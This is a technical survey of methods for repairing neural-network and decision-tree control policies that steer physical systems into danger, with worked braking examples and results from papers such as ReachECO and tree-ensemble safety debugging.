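# Repairing unsafe learned control policies: open technical and institutional problems

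## What an unsafe learned controller is, and what it means to repair one

Policy repair means changing a trained controller so that it stops steering a machine into danger but otherwise behaves as it did before. Most of these controllers are neural networks, and they run physical machines such as cars, spacecraft, underwater vehicles and powered prostheses. Engineers turn to repair, instead of training a new controller, when the existing one works well overall but fails in some situations found through testing or mathematical analysis.

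### How training yields a controller, and what the average hides

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of a task (a small reward for progress, a large penalty for a collision), and lets the machine act, usually in simulation. A training algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely. The result is a control policy, a rule π that maps the state x of the system to the next control action, π(x). For a car following another car, the state might be just the distance between them and the closing speed, and the action how hard to brake or accelerate. The approach is most appealing when the desired behaviour is hard to program by hand but easy to score, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair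 of Learned Controllers*.

Training raises the expected sum of rewards over a run, averaged over the runs that the policy is likely to produce, and a rare disaster barely changes that average. Suppose a delivery policy earns 100 points a trip but crashes on one trip in 10,000, losing 1,000 points each time. The crashes lower its average by a tenth of a point, and an engineer who watches 1,000 test trips has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no crash. If the policy crashes because it brakes slightly late, and braking late also saves 0.2 points' worth of time on every trip, then the dangerous policy scores higher than a safe one, and a perfect training algorithm would pick it.

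*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, describes this as a mismatch of objectives. The user wants the best policy among the safe ones, but reinforcement learning optimises a proxy in which a failure is a negative reward that positive rewards can offset. A network may also respond badly to inputs that did not appear in training. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) gives this as the reason makers of assistive devices, such as lower-leg prostheses, rarely use neural-network policies.

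Measurements by Kresse and colleagues support this arithmetic. They compared four controllers on a simulated docking task. The mean rewards were between 2.99 and 3.10, too close to be a basis for choosing among the controllers. In 1,000 runs of each, one controller was always safe and the other three failed in 4 to 5 per cent of runs, with the highest-reward controller failing most often.

A starker example is a benchmark from Cascioli and colleagues in which a truck moves along a line of locations on icy roads, where the same action can have more than one outcome. The learned policy (an ensemble of decision trees, trained to imitate a neural network) reached its goal in 91.6 per cent of sampled runs. But 99.6 per cent of the starting states that the researchers examined had at least one possible run that ended in failure. A policy can therefore succeed in most runs and still be unsafe, because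 a safety requirement covers every possible run.

Sometimes the reward function leaves out the danger. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to drive an under-powered car up a hill in as few steps as possible, and then considered a speed limit at the top. The policy needed 83.8 steps on average, and every run they plot broke the limit, but this had no effect on the score.

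### A car that brakes half a second late

Most of the vocabulary of the field fits into one small example. A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². A car at speed v that brakes at rate b needs v²/2b metres to stop, here 400/10 = 40 m. The policy issues a new action every half second, and with 45 m to go it issues "coast". Ignoring drag, the car holds its speed and covers 10 m before the next decision. Now 35 m remain and the car still needs 40. From this point on the policy does everything right and brakes as hard as the car can:

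| Time since the decision to coast | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45 m | 20 m/s | 40 m |
| 0.5 s | 35 m | 20 m/s | 40 m |
| 1.5 s | 17.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m |
| 2.5 s | 5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m |
| 3.1 s | 0 m | 7 m/s | 5 m |

The car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, roughly 3 seconds after the decision to coast. The 5 m shortfall develops in the first half second and then stays constant, because full braking reduces the remaining road and the stopping distance at the same rate.

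The policy and the car form a closed loop: each action changes the state on which the policy bases its next action. In symbols, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), where f stands for the dynamics, the physical behaviour of the car. A specification is a precise statement of what the loop must always or never do. Here, the specification is that the distance d to the obstacle always stays above zero. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time, to write specifications. It gives each run a verdict and a margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it does not. For "d is always above zero", the margin is the smallest distance in the run. If the car had braked at once, the margin would have been 5 m.

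The unsafe set contains the states that count as failures, which for the car are all states with d at or below zero. The larger losing set contains every state from which no policy can keep the system out of the unsafe set. For the car, this means the collisions plus all states in which d is less than v²/2b. At 35 m and 20 m/s, the car has not collided yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. Few systems have a formula for this boundary. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result that computing it exactly is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, which means that no algorithm can do it in every case.

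Whether a state is lost depends on the physics and the available actions, but whether it is safe in practice also depends on the policy. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy stays safe forever. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this set from the states that currently satisfy the constraints. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes it from the largest feasible set, which contains the states from which at least one policy stays safe. Every policy's feasible set lies inside the largest one, as *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, and the losing set is everything outside the largest one. There can therefore be states that are outside a policy's feasible set but not in the losing set, where a better policy would stay safe and this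 one does not. Repair can add only these states to the policy's feasible set. The car at 45 m is in one of them.

A counterexample is a state or trajectory that shows the policy violating its specification, such as the start at 45 m and 20 m/s or the whole run in the table. A failed proof is weaker evidence that a policy is unsafe. Lu and colleagues use a verifier that is sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe system, but it may fail to certify a safe one. When such a verifier fails to certify a policy, the policy may or may not be unsafe.

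The fault is the decision that takes the system from a state that could still be kept safe into the losing set. Cascioli and colleagues take this definition from earlier work by some of the same researchers. They note that a driving policy may stop at a red light 17 times before it decides to drive too fast, so a failing run can contain many decisions that need no correction. Where actions have only one outcome, a failing run that begins outside the losing set contains exactly one fault, because no action leads back out of that set. If the car's policy issued an action every tenth of a second, it would coast at 45 m, 43 m and 41 m. Only the last of these decisions is the fault, because it leaves the car with 39 m, which is in the losing set.

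The last decision before the impact, at 3.0 s, is full braking. That is the best action available, so a repair that blocked it would make the crash worse.

A filter that rejects any action leading straight to a collision does little better. Suppose the policy coasts all the way. At 15 m the filter allows this, because half a second later the car will still be 5 m from the obstacle. At 5 m the filter brakes, but the car hits the obstacle at 18.7 m/s instead of 20. Kresse and colleagues reject suppressing actions before unsafe states because the action that caused the violation may lie many steps back. A filter that compared the next state with the losing set, rather than with the unsafe set, would have stopped the coasting at 45 m. Any remedy that works has to change the action that caused the violation, so it needs either knowledge of the losing set or a search that looks several steps ahead.

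### The repair problem

Researchers used the word "repair" before it was defined. In *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015), Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella verified policies from reinforcement learning by probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely a model of the system is to fail. They then repaired the policies with greedy local changes until they met the requirements. The aim was a negligible probability of collision between robot and human. They used the word again in the title of *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning* (2018).

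Zhou and colleagues introduced "policy repair" as the name of a formally defined problem for neural-network controllers in a 2020 paper. Their method fine-tunes a policy on the corrections that a safety controller makes at run time. In the stricter form of the problem, which they call minimally deviating repair, the task is to find the policy whose actions differ least from those of the original, among the policies that the safety controller would never overrule.

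The problem can also do without a safety controller. Given

- an original policy π₀,
- a model f of the dynamics,
- a set X₀ of initial states, and
- an unsafe set U,

find a policy π′ such that the closed loop of π′ and f, started anywhere in X₀, never enters U, and such that the difference D(π′, π₀) is as small as possible. For a physical system the condition has to cover the motion between decisions as well as the moments of decision. A car that is clear of a pedestrian at every half-second mark may still have driven through one in between.

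The safety condition can be met only if X₀ contains no states from the losing set. No repair can keep a car safe if it starts at 35 m and 20 m/s. Cascioli and colleagues encountered this problem in one of their 13 benchmark domains, an icy-road problem for which no safe policy exists. The controller's structure can also limit what a repair can do. Their policies add up values stored in the leaves of decision trees, so two states that reach the same leaf in every tree get the same values. If action 1 is a fault in one of these states, action 2 is a fault in the other, and there is no third action, then no adjustment of the stored values can fix both states. The repair must first add a tree that separates them.

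How to measure D is less settled. Zhou and colleagues average the difference in actions over the states that the new policy visits. Kresse and colleagues repair controllers that divide the state space into cells with one fixed action each. They search for an assignment of actions close to the original, and accept a good one when finding the best takes too long. Lu and colleagues count outcomes instead. Every starting region that a verifier had proved safe before the repair must still pass afterwards, and as many of the other regions as possible should pass too. These measures can give very different results, because a slight change of action near the losing set determines whether the system stops or crashes, while a large change far from any obstacle may have no consequence.

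The smallest sufficient change for the car is to brake at about 2.4 m/s² instead of coasting. Braking at 1 m/s² is still a fault, because half a second later the car has 35.1 m left and needs 38 m to stop. Braking at 2.4 m/s² leaves the car on the very edge of the losing set, so it works only if the policy brakes at full force from then on. The policy in the table happens to do so. A policy that would have braked gently at the next decision needs a second correction there, and perhaps a third after that. Braking harder at the start would be a bigger change to one decision but might make the later corrections unnecessary.

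### What distinguishes repair from its neighbours

Unlike repair, safe reinforcement learning trains a new policy for both reward and safety. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the goal is a policy that stays safe from every state where safety is possible. Repair requires safety only from X₀, but it also requires the new policy to resemble the old one.

There are practical reasons for the second demand, that the repaired policy resemble the old one. Zhou and colleagues assume that the person making the repair has the network but not the original training data, and perhaps not the cost function that defined good performance. In that case, the old policy is the best available record of good performance. Resemblance also keeps past testing useful, because test results for the old policy apply to the new one only on runs where the two act alike.

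Repairing a closed loop is easily confused with correcting single outputs, because researchers call both "repair" and both may alter a neural network. When an image classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit, the engineer knows the right label, and correcting it does not affect which image comes next. The requirement concerns one input and one output at a time, as do some requirements on controllers. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) defines repair as adjusting the network's parameters so that the output meets a stated condition for a given set of inputs, while the policy keeps its performance. One such condition is a bound on how fast the control signal may change. An engineer can check it from the network's inputs and outputs, without a model of the prosthetic leg or its wearer.

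For the car, "never command more than 5 m/s² of braking" would be a requirement of that sort, but "never hit the obstacle" would not, because no single pair of state and action in the braking example is wrong on its face. Coasting at 45 m is wrong only because the brakes cannot stop the car in time afterwards. The engineer was given the right answer for the stop sign, but here the right action has to be worked out from the dynamics. The repair must also check the states that the new action leads to, some of which the old policy may never have visited.

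An engineer who already knows the losing set can restate the safety requirement as a condition on single outputs, such as "choose no action that leaves the car with less than v²/2b", and then apply the methods for single outputs. Kresse and colleagues argue that when the boundary of the losing set is unknown, this only moves the difficulty into finding it. Their method, ReachECO, instead derives its conditions from failed safety proofs.

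Researchers disagree about how to correct an unsafe policy. Some want to edit the policy and prove the result safe, some want to retrain it on its failures, and others want to leave it unchanged and guard against unsafe actions while it runs. The choice depends on whether a repair preserves safe behaviour, whether a proof about a model of the machine holds for the machine itself, and whether such proofs can scale to systems of realistic size. It also depends on what evidence safety authorities will accept and when a changed controller needs new approval.

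## The case for editing the policy and proving the result

Researchers who favour editing hold that a fix to a safety-critical controller should be small, confined to where the controller goes wrong, and backed by a proof. They distrust retraining because it changes every weight in a network at once. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Safe-by-Repair*, object that repeated rounds of training and checking can keep gaining one safety property by undoing another. Kresse and colleagues borrow their approach from chip design. When the requirements for a finished circuit change, engineers issue an engineering change order, a small patch that leaves the rest of the circuit unchanged.

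Such an edit requires knowledge that retraining doesn't. The engineer has to know which parameters produce the faulty behaviour, which is hard to know in an ordinary neural network because almost any weight can affect the output in almost any state. A proof about a moving machine also needs a model of how the machine moves. Most researchers who favour this approach avoid the first difficulty by using special kinds of controller whose parts are easier to tell apart. Their strongest results apply to those controllers, so an engineer who already has an ordinary network cannot always use these results.

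### From single outputs to closed loops

The first repair methods with guarantees corrected single outputs of networks studied without a machine attached. Goldberger and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest change to the weights that would make the correction, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) developed what they called provable repair. Fu and Li's REASSURE (2022) adds small patch networks instead. It works on networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each, so a patch can target the faulty regions.

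*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* lists drawbacks of using all three methods on robots. Goldberger and colleagues change only the last layer, which may not be enough to repair the policy. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair makes the output jump abruptly between neighbouring inputs, and it cannot handle more than three inputs. REASSURE may not scale to many inputs, because it has to divide the input space into linear regions. These criticisms come from a paper that proposes a competing method, but its experiments support the first one. For two of the paper's three safety requirements, no change to the last layer was enough.

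The paper's method, NNRepLayer, can change any one layer and holds the others fixed. It takes a set of sample inputs (150 in the experiments) and writes the network's calculation for each one as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU unit is active. The safety requirement becomes a hard constraint at every sample where it applies. A solver then searches for weights that meet all the constraints and keep the squared error on the training data low. Because the error is quadratic and some variables are whole numbers, the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program.

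The guarantee covers only the samples given to the solver, but in tests on the prosthesis data the correction also worked on most other unsafe inputs. NNRepLayer corrected 99 per cent of the unsafe test outputs for a limit on the ankle angle, 98 per cent for a limit on how fast the angle may change, and 93 per cent for a rule against certain combinations of thigh and ankle angle. It made fewer than 0.2 per cent of the safe test inputs unsafe. Training a new network from scratch did as well on the first two requirements but corrected only 76 per cent of violations on the third. REASSURE matched the others on the angle limit, but on the rate limit it corrected 19 per cent of violations and made 85 per cent of the safe inputs unsafe. A volunteer also walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes with repaired networks, which kept to the angle and rate limits.

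To extend the guarantee beyond the samples, the paper proposes alternating the repair with a sound verifier that supplies new violations. If this process terminates, the requirement holds for every input in the stated region, but nothing guarantees that it will. The repair is also computationally heavy, taking between several minutes and ten hours for layers of at most 256 units.

NNRepLayer corrects single outputs, so it cannot by itself deal with a decision that is harmful only because of its later consequences. Santa Cruz and colleagues also account for the dynamics of the controlled system. Their networks use a two-level lattice architecture, which evaluates a list of linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of those minima. Every linear function the controller applies therefore has its own row of parameters, so if the controller misbehaves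 in some state, an engineer can look up which function was in force there.

The repair then solves two convex optimisation problems, for which efficient solvers exist. The first changes the faulty rule as little as possible so that the next state is no longer unsafe. The second adjusts the other rules so that the network still selects the corrected one in that state. Both also limit the size of the parameters. This limits how far the machine can travel from a set of starting states that was safe before the repair, so those states stay safe for a fixed number of steps.

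The method requires known dynamics in which the control action enters linearly, a known failing state, and a set of starting states already proven safe. It corrects states whose next step is unsafe, so it can't fix an earlier mistake unless the engineer already knows the losing set and specifies it as the unsafe set.

Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must not cross a line, and the two problems took 1.9 and 6.5 seconds to solve. The test is weak evidence that safe behaviour survives the repair. The bound covered seven steps of 0.01 seconds each. At 0.3 m/s the car moves about 2 cm in that time, and the protected starting states were more than 3 m from the line, so no steering command could have made the car cross it.

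### Debugging a policy made of decision trees

Cascioli and colleagues handle mistakes that take several steps to cause harm. They chose policies made of decision trees because edits to a tree are easy to confine. In each tree (the experiments used 20), yes-or-no tests send a state to a single leaf, which holds a score for every action. The policy adds up the scores from all the trees and takes the action with the highest total. Only the leaves that the state reaches affect the decision.

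Suppose the car that brakes too late has a two-tree policy. At 41 m from the obstacle, the first tree's leaf scores coasting at 0.6 and braking at 0.3, and the second tree's leaf scores them at 0.2 and 0.4. The car coasts because the total for coasting is 0.8 and the total for braking is 0.7. If an engineer raises the braking score in either leaf by slightly more than 0.1, the car brakes. Every other state that reaches that leaf gets the same increase, so the car may now also brake at 40.5 m without a separate correction, but it may also brake in a state where coasting was fine.

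The full debugging loop has four steps:

1. Fuzzing generates runs of the policy and steers uncertain outcomes towards failure, in order to find unsafe runs.
2. Fault analysis goes through each unsafe run and picks out the faults.
3. Leaf repair makes the smallest total change to the leaf scores such that the policy no longer takes the faulty action in any of the faulty states. This is a mixed-integer linear program, and if it has no solution, the method adds a tree that tells the conflicting states apart.
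4. When fuzzing finds no new faults, a verifier searches for any remaining unsafe run. If it finds one, the run goes back to fault analysis.

The first two steps come from *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues). The default verifier, from *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues), groups states into classes and checks the classes instead of the individual states. Fault analysis is difficult because it has to decide whether any policy could have stayed safe from a given state. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) shows that the most effective earlier algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, and presents a polynomial-time alternative.

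Leaf repair guarantees that the policy will choose a different action in each faulty state, but not that the new action will be safe. For example, the policy might switch from coasting to accelerating when both are faults. The loop therefore keeps every fault it finds. Because a faulty state lies outside the losing set, at least one action there is not a fault, and the loop can rule out the bad ones in turn.

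This reasoning leads to the termination theorem: if the number of states is finite and a safe policy exists, the loop ends in finite time with a policy that the verifier has proved safe. The theorem assumes unlimited time and memory. It also assumes that fuzzing has some chance of producing each possible run, that fault analysis finds every fault on a run, that leaf repair always succeeds, and that the verifier always reaches the right answer. Cascioli and colleagues say that their components meet these conditions. The theorem does not apply to systems with infinitely many states, such as any system with continuous position and speed, because fault analysis and verification may never finish.

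The main results cover 21 problem instances from 13 domains. In six instances, a verifier proved the final policy safe. In twelve, the policy became safer, but the verifier ran out of time or memory before it could prove anything. The remaining three produced no safer policy. Two ran out of time or memory in earlier steps, and for the third no safe policy exists.

The gains were often large even without a proof. In a car-following task, the original policy was unsafe from 22.4 per cent of the starting states the researchers examined. After the loop corrected 2,224 faults, they found no unsafe starting state, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 77.6 to 100 per cent. When they instead blocked the same faulty actions in only those 2,224 states, the unsafe share stayed at 22.4 per cent, so nearly all the benefit came from leaf changes spreading to similar states.

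But the verifier ran out of memory on the car-following task and the other two tasks with continuous variables. All six proofs are for discrete planning problems. On the benchmarks that most resemble physical machines, the loop worked well for testing and correcting policies but produced no certificate.

Cascioli and colleagues report that making policies safer did not make them less likely to reach the goal, except in a block-stacking domain. There the repaired policy began to cycle, and in one instance its success rate fell from 92 to 37 per cent. Their results also include a smaller drop, from 17.2 to 13.8 per cent, in one of the icy-road problems. Some of the safety gains mean little in practice. In the Transport domain, the unsafe share fell from 2.3 per cent to zero, but the policy never reached its goal in any sampled run, before or after repair.

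Verification took most of the computing time and changed the policy's measured safety in only one instance, where it helped to lower the unsafe share from 29.3 per cent to zero. In the other instances, fuzzing alone had already found all the faults. The proof still mattered because without it an engineer cannot tell whether a policy has no faults or just undiscovered ones.

### ReachECO: corrections from a failed proof

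ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, derives its corrections from the point where a safety proof fails. They apply it to differentiable weightless controllers, which are networks of small lookup tables. Gradient descent can train these controllers like other networks, but they convert exactly into a digital circuit. Because the action is constant within each rectangular cell of the state space, the verifier only has to approximate the physics, not the network.

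The procedure starts with forward reachability. The verifier covers the starting states with boxes. For each box, it computes one region that contains every state possible at the next decision and another that contains every state the system could pass through on the way. Both regions may also include states the system cannot reach. A box fails if the system might enter the unsafe set on the way or arrive in a state that ReachECO has already shown to be lost.

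For the car that coasts at 45 m and then brakes fully, the analysis finds no problem until the decision at 3.0 seconds. The car is then 0.6 m from the obstacle and moving at 7.5 m/s, and it hits the obstacle within the next half second. The failing box becomes an obligation, which pairs a box with the number of future steps for which some choice of actions must keep the system safe. This number starts at 1.

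No action at 0.6 m prevents the crash. ReachECO therefore goes back to the decision at 2.5 seconds and raises the requirement to two safe steps. At that point the car is 5 m away and moving at 10 m/s, and again no action works. The search continues backwards to the first decision, where the requirement is seven safe steps and braking at 45 m satisfies it. The requirement has to grow because, if ReachECO required only one safe step at 2.5 seconds, it would accept full braking there, which merely delays the crash by half a second.

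The search is more demanding with boxes than with single states, because the states in one box can spread over several cells by the next decision. An action counts as safe only if each of the resulting boxes also has a safe action, and so on for the required number of steps.

ReachECO stores every safe continuation it finds, because corrections for different failures may conflict. Fixing one failure might require braking in a cell where fixing another requires steering, but each cell can have only one action. A constraint solver looks for a single assignment of actions that satisfies all the stored requirements, and spends at most 60 seconds finding the one closest to the original. If no assignment works, ReachECO goes further back in time for some failures and tries again.

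After each repair, forward analysis resumes from the earliest step the change could have affected. If every state possible at the next step is already possible at the current step, no new states can appear later, and the controller is safe forever. Otherwise the analysis stops after a fixed number of steps, and the certificate covers only those steps.

The last stage turns the repair into a circuit patch:

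π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x) Δ_q

Here the sum runs over the changed cells q, g_q(x) is 1 if the state x lies in cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the stored correction to the controller's output. The patch adds exactly zero outside the changed cells. It runs alongside the original circuit and causes no delay.

### What the theorems promise

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of this procedure. One is soundness, which means that if ReachECO returns a controller, no run of the modelled system from the starting region enters the unsafe set within the certified time. This guarantee depends on the computed regions containing every possible motion. They derived the bounds on motion between decisions separately for each benchmark, at first with help from generative AI tools, and say they reviewed the results. An error in those bounds would invalidate the certificate without any visible sign.

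Termination means that the procedure stops, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown", so the theorem does not guarantee a repair. Termination requires a finite number of cells, actions and steps, and a solver that finds a joint repair whenever one exists.

Relative completeness comes closest to such a promise. If some controller on the same cells would pass the verifier's test, and the search tries every action, ReachECO returns a certified controller. The guarantee is "relative" because a safe controller can fail the test if the computed regions are too loose. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational", since the number of possible actions may be large. They also prove a weaker version for partial search, which requires trying at least the actions that the successful controller would use.

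### Cruise control

In the main experiment, a car follows another that moves at constant speed. The benchmark is stylised, with relative acceleration of up to 100 m/s², about ten times that of gravity. But its losing set has a simple formula, so the researchers could vary how much of it they revealed. They trained five controllers, each of which crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of its 1,000 runs. After repair none crashed, and the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

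They compared ReachECO with three alternatives. In supervised fine-tuning, a verifier finds failing states, and the network then trains on the correct action in those states, full braking, mixed with examples of its old safe behaviour. REASSURE was also given the failing regions and the correct action. STLGym, which continues reinforcement learning with a reward based on the safety specification, received neither.

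| Method | Given the losing set | Certified safe | Time | States with a changed command | Mean change in command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | Yes | Could not be checked | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
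| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym, ReLU network | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

Commands range from −1 to 1, and the times for REASSURE and STLGym exclude verification. Among the methods that obtained a certificate, ReachECO was the fastest and changed the command in the fewest states. Its advantage in the size of the change is less clear, because fine-tuning the ReLU network gave the same mean change, spread over about six times as many states.

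REASSURE made the smallest edits of all, in contrast to its poor results on the prosthesis, but the comparison with ReachECO is uneven. REASSURE had less to correct, because its ReLU network crashed in 12.7 per cent of runs before the repair, while the five lookup-table controllers averaged about 25 per cent. The verifier also could not process the patched network's structure, so nobody knows whether it was safe. STLGym failed more clearly, because sampled runs that started close to the losing set still ended in collisions at every checkpoint of all five training runs. The researchers therefore did not attempt a proof.

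Verification and repair were much faster when more of the losing set was known. On a smaller version of the task, with starting gaps of up to 30 m, they took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO kept no record of lost states. Recording lost states during the search cut this to 29 seconds, and using a partial losing set computed in advance cut it to 11 seconds. With the exact losing set, they took 3 seconds, because a fatal decision failed the check immediately and ReachECO did not have to search back from the crash.

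These repairs were fast largely because the researchers already knew much about the problem. Engineers usually do not know the losing set, which was the argument for reasoning over many steps. Without it, ReachECO had to look 11 or more steps ahead on the larger task, with gaps of up to 100 m, and searching over 11 candidate actions became infeasible. It finished in 19 seconds only because the researchers restricted the search to full braking, which they knew to be the right remedy. That remedy is obvious for a car following another car, but in many systems the remedy depends on the state. Kresse and colleagues list the computation required for these deep searches as a limitation and suggest using prior knowledge of the losing set to reduce it.

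### Docking a spacecraft

In the second experiment, a spacecraft approaches a docking point under a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. No entrant in a 2025 verification competition certified the full starting region of this benchmark. Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting region and followed the craft to the dock, which took more than 850 steps. ReachECO certified all three of their controllers in between 15 and 65 minutes. However, these controllers were of a type chosen for ease of verification, so the result does not show that ReachECO's verifier would have done better on the competition's network.

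The least safe of the three controllers broke the speed limit in 24 per cent of sampled runs from the starting region. ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. In hardware, the patch still needed about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the controller's own 6,900 or so. A cruder patch, which corrected every cell from which the craft could become unsafe, reachable or not, would have needed at least 120,000.

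ReachECO certified another controller without changing it, because its proof succeeded for every state in the starting region. The same controller had failed in 4.4 per cent of runs that began on a circle 130 m from the dock and partly outside the starting region, and those failures remain. The proof is correct, but it covers only the starting states that the engineer specified.

The docking model and the car model in the third experiment each have four state variables, and the cruise-control model has two. Kresse and colleagues describe scaling to systems with more variables as the most important challenge ahead.

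### A danger that 1,000 runs did not show

A repair may not always remove a real danger. In the third experiment, a simulated car has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 runs from random starting states without an unsafe event, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO searched up to three steps deep and changed the steering in 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells. The repaired controller passed verification, and the whole process took 42 seconds.

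Either explanation could be right, and Kresse and colleagues do not decide between them. The original controller may have had a rare fault that the test runs missed. A perfect record over 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The layout also makes a near miss plausible, since the whole starting region lies directly opposite the first obstacle and the car draws level with that obstacle at about the third step.

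The collision may also have been an artefact of the calculation. At each step the verifier encloses the possible states in an axis-aligned rectangle. A set of cars with slightly different headings spreads into a curved shape, and the rectangle around it includes corners that no car can reach. The next step starts from the whole rectangle, so the overestimate grows. Some of the changed cells lie in places that the sampled runs almost never visited, which is consistent with this explanation but also with a rare fault.

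A false alarm is more likely to come from the growth of the rectangles from step to step than from the bound on motion between decisions. That bound lets the car drift in any direction at full speed, but the verifier divides each one-second step into 100 parts before accepting a failure. At the speeds in this task, the bound then adds a margin of only one or two centimetres.

An engineer could find out whether a predicted collision is real by running the original controller thousands of times from the states suspected of leading to it. ReachECO identifies those states by tracing each failing box back to the earlier boxes that led to it, so the engineer wouldn't have to sample the whole starting region. One collision would show that the danger was real. If no run ended in a collision, and the predicted collision disappeared when the verifier used smaller boxes, the repair would have corrected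 an error in the analysis.

People who favour this approach accept false alarms because changing 39 cells is a minor alteration and the resulting controller comes with a proof. Looser bounds cause more false alarms, each of which changes a decision that was safe. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that their present bounds are coarse and specific to each benchmark, and that tighter ones could reduce the number of unnecessary repairs.

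## The case for retraining on the failures

ReachECO depends on a controller made of lookup tables and on equations for how the machine moves, and many controllers come with neither. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) repaired a policy that plays the video game Super Mario Bros. Its input for each decision is a stack of four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. That is far too many to divide the input space into cells, and the game comes without equations of motion.

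Fine-tuning, or continuing to train an existing network on new data, still works in such a case. The engineer needs a simulator that can run the policy and a way to tell whether a run was unsafe. The network can have any structure that ordinary training can handle.

Retraining spreads a correction to failures that nobody has found yet because it changes every weight, which supporters of editing consider a drawback. A network that learns to brake at 45 m from an obstacle will probably brake at 44 m and 46 m too. In the car-following task of Cascioli and colleagues, nearly all the benefit came from this kind of spread, although they edited decision trees rather than retraining a network.

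Fine-tuning can also improve performance, because the policy keeps learning from reward while it learns to be safe. It also takes less work than developers' usual response to a disappointing policy, which is to adjust the reward function and restart training. Tappler and colleagues compare that to rewriting a program from scratch every time a test fails.

The network needs some signal about which behaviour to prefer. Researchers have derived this signal from formal specifications, learned estimates of safety, and examples of safe runs. The main methods described here date from 2022 to 2024, and work on training from specifications continued in 2025 and 2026.

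### Rewards from a specification

Signal temporal logic assigns each run a margin, called its robustness, which is negative when the run breaks the specification. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives a cruise-control rule that the gap to the car ahead must always exceed 5. Suppose the unit is metres and the gap, measured once a second, is 12, 9, 6, 4 and 7 m. Subtracting 5 gives margins of 7, 4, 1, −1 and 2 m.

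"Always" takes the smallest margin, so this run scores −1. "Eventually" takes the largest, so a rule that the gap must exceed 5 m at some point would give a score of 7. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign. These operations can be nested. For example, a more lenient rule might require that, at each of the first four readings, the gap exceeds 5 m either then or one second later. The larger margins in each pair are 7, 4, 1 and 2, and the smallest of these is 1, so the run satisfies this rule by 1 m even though it breaks the "always" rule by 1 m.

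*Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson, 2022) introduces STLGym, a tool that automatically turns signal temporal logic specifications into reward functions, which engineers otherwise write by hand and adjust by trial and error. The tool can train a new policy or refine an existing one, and refining is a form of repair.

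A robustness score gives the training algorithm more information than a fixed penalty because it measures how badly a run failed. If the required gap is 5 m and the gap shrinks to 1 m in one run and 4 m in another, the fixed penalty is the same for both, but the robustness scores are −4 and −1. The algorithm can use this difference to favor braking slightly earlier, even though both runs failed.

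Good moments in a run also can't make up for a bad one, because the score for "always" depends only on the worst moment. But training averages over runs, so slightly higher scores in most runs can outweigh a rare crash. In the cruise-control comparison by Kresse and colleagues, policies trained with STLGym still crashed.

Robustness also makes learning harder, because it depends on the history of a run. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually assume that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next (the Markov assumption). Suppose two cars are both 20 m behind the car ahead and travelling at the same speed, but one came within 3 m earlier in its run. Under the 5 m rule, that car can now score at most −2, while the other can still earn a positive score. If the policy's input contains only the current gap and speed, the algorithm can't distinguish the two situations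 and learns a value somewhere between the two correct ones.

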